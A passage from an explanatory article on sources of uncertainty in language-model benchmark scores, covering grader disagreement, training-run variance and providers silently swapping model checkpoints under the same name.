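Whether these differences count as error depends on the claim. A company that puts every request into one fixed template can leave out V_wording for that template, but a company whose customers write their own instructions has to include it. V_grader is needed for a claim that 94% of responses are safe, because another reasonable grader might have given a different figure, but not for a claim that a particular grader judged 94% of them safe. Messing's intervals allow for new graders, so they are too wide for a claim about a fixed panel, and in simulations they contained that panel's average 99% to 100% of the time.

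If a grader takes five points off every model, the ranking stays the same, but a model could wrongly fail a test that requires 80%. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) measured how much graders differ by having seven language models score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 qualities, such as sentiment and clarity. On average, 34% of the variance in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33% from the models' general tendencies to score high or low, and 32% from their different reactions to particular transcripts.

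Averaging the scores from all seven models gave reliable rankings of the transcripts for ten of the 13 measures, but reliable score levels for only five. Precise instructions did not ensure agreement. The models agreed least on a measure that required them to count specific words, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text. Only 4% of the variance on that measure came from shared differences between transcripts. A short program would be a better grader for such a task.

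Training-run variance matters for claims about a training method, but not for claims about one deployed checkpoint. If a researcher trains each of two methods once, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, even on a benchmark with unlimited questions. That difference would have to exceed 2.8 points to be significant. With five runs of each method, a difference of about 1.2 points between their average scores would be enough, provided the researcher already knows the standard deviation.

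### When a served model changes under the same name

People who use a model through a provider's service usually identify the checkpoint only by name, and the provider can replace the checkpoint without changing the name. Messing gives an example from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades other models' answers from 1 to 10. The benchmark's code specifies the grader by a general name instead of a dated version, and that name has referred to different versions over time. The same answers could therefore get different scores in different months.

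The provider can also replace the checkpoint of the model under test partway through a set of repeated samples. The average then describes neither version, and the usual standard error does not reveal the change. Comparing the earlier samples with the later ones might reveal it, because the prompts are the same and only output noise can hide a real change. On the invented benchmark, detecting a four-point change with 80% power would take about ten samples per prompt from each version.

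A tester who finds such a change can't tell from the outputs whether the provider changed the weights, the hidden instructions or the serving software. The cause matters to a researcher who wants to attribute the change to new training, though a customer may not care. Some services offer dated versions that are meant to stay fixed, and using them for both the model and the grader is sensible. Otherwise, the tester should take all the samples for a comparison within a short period and record the date.
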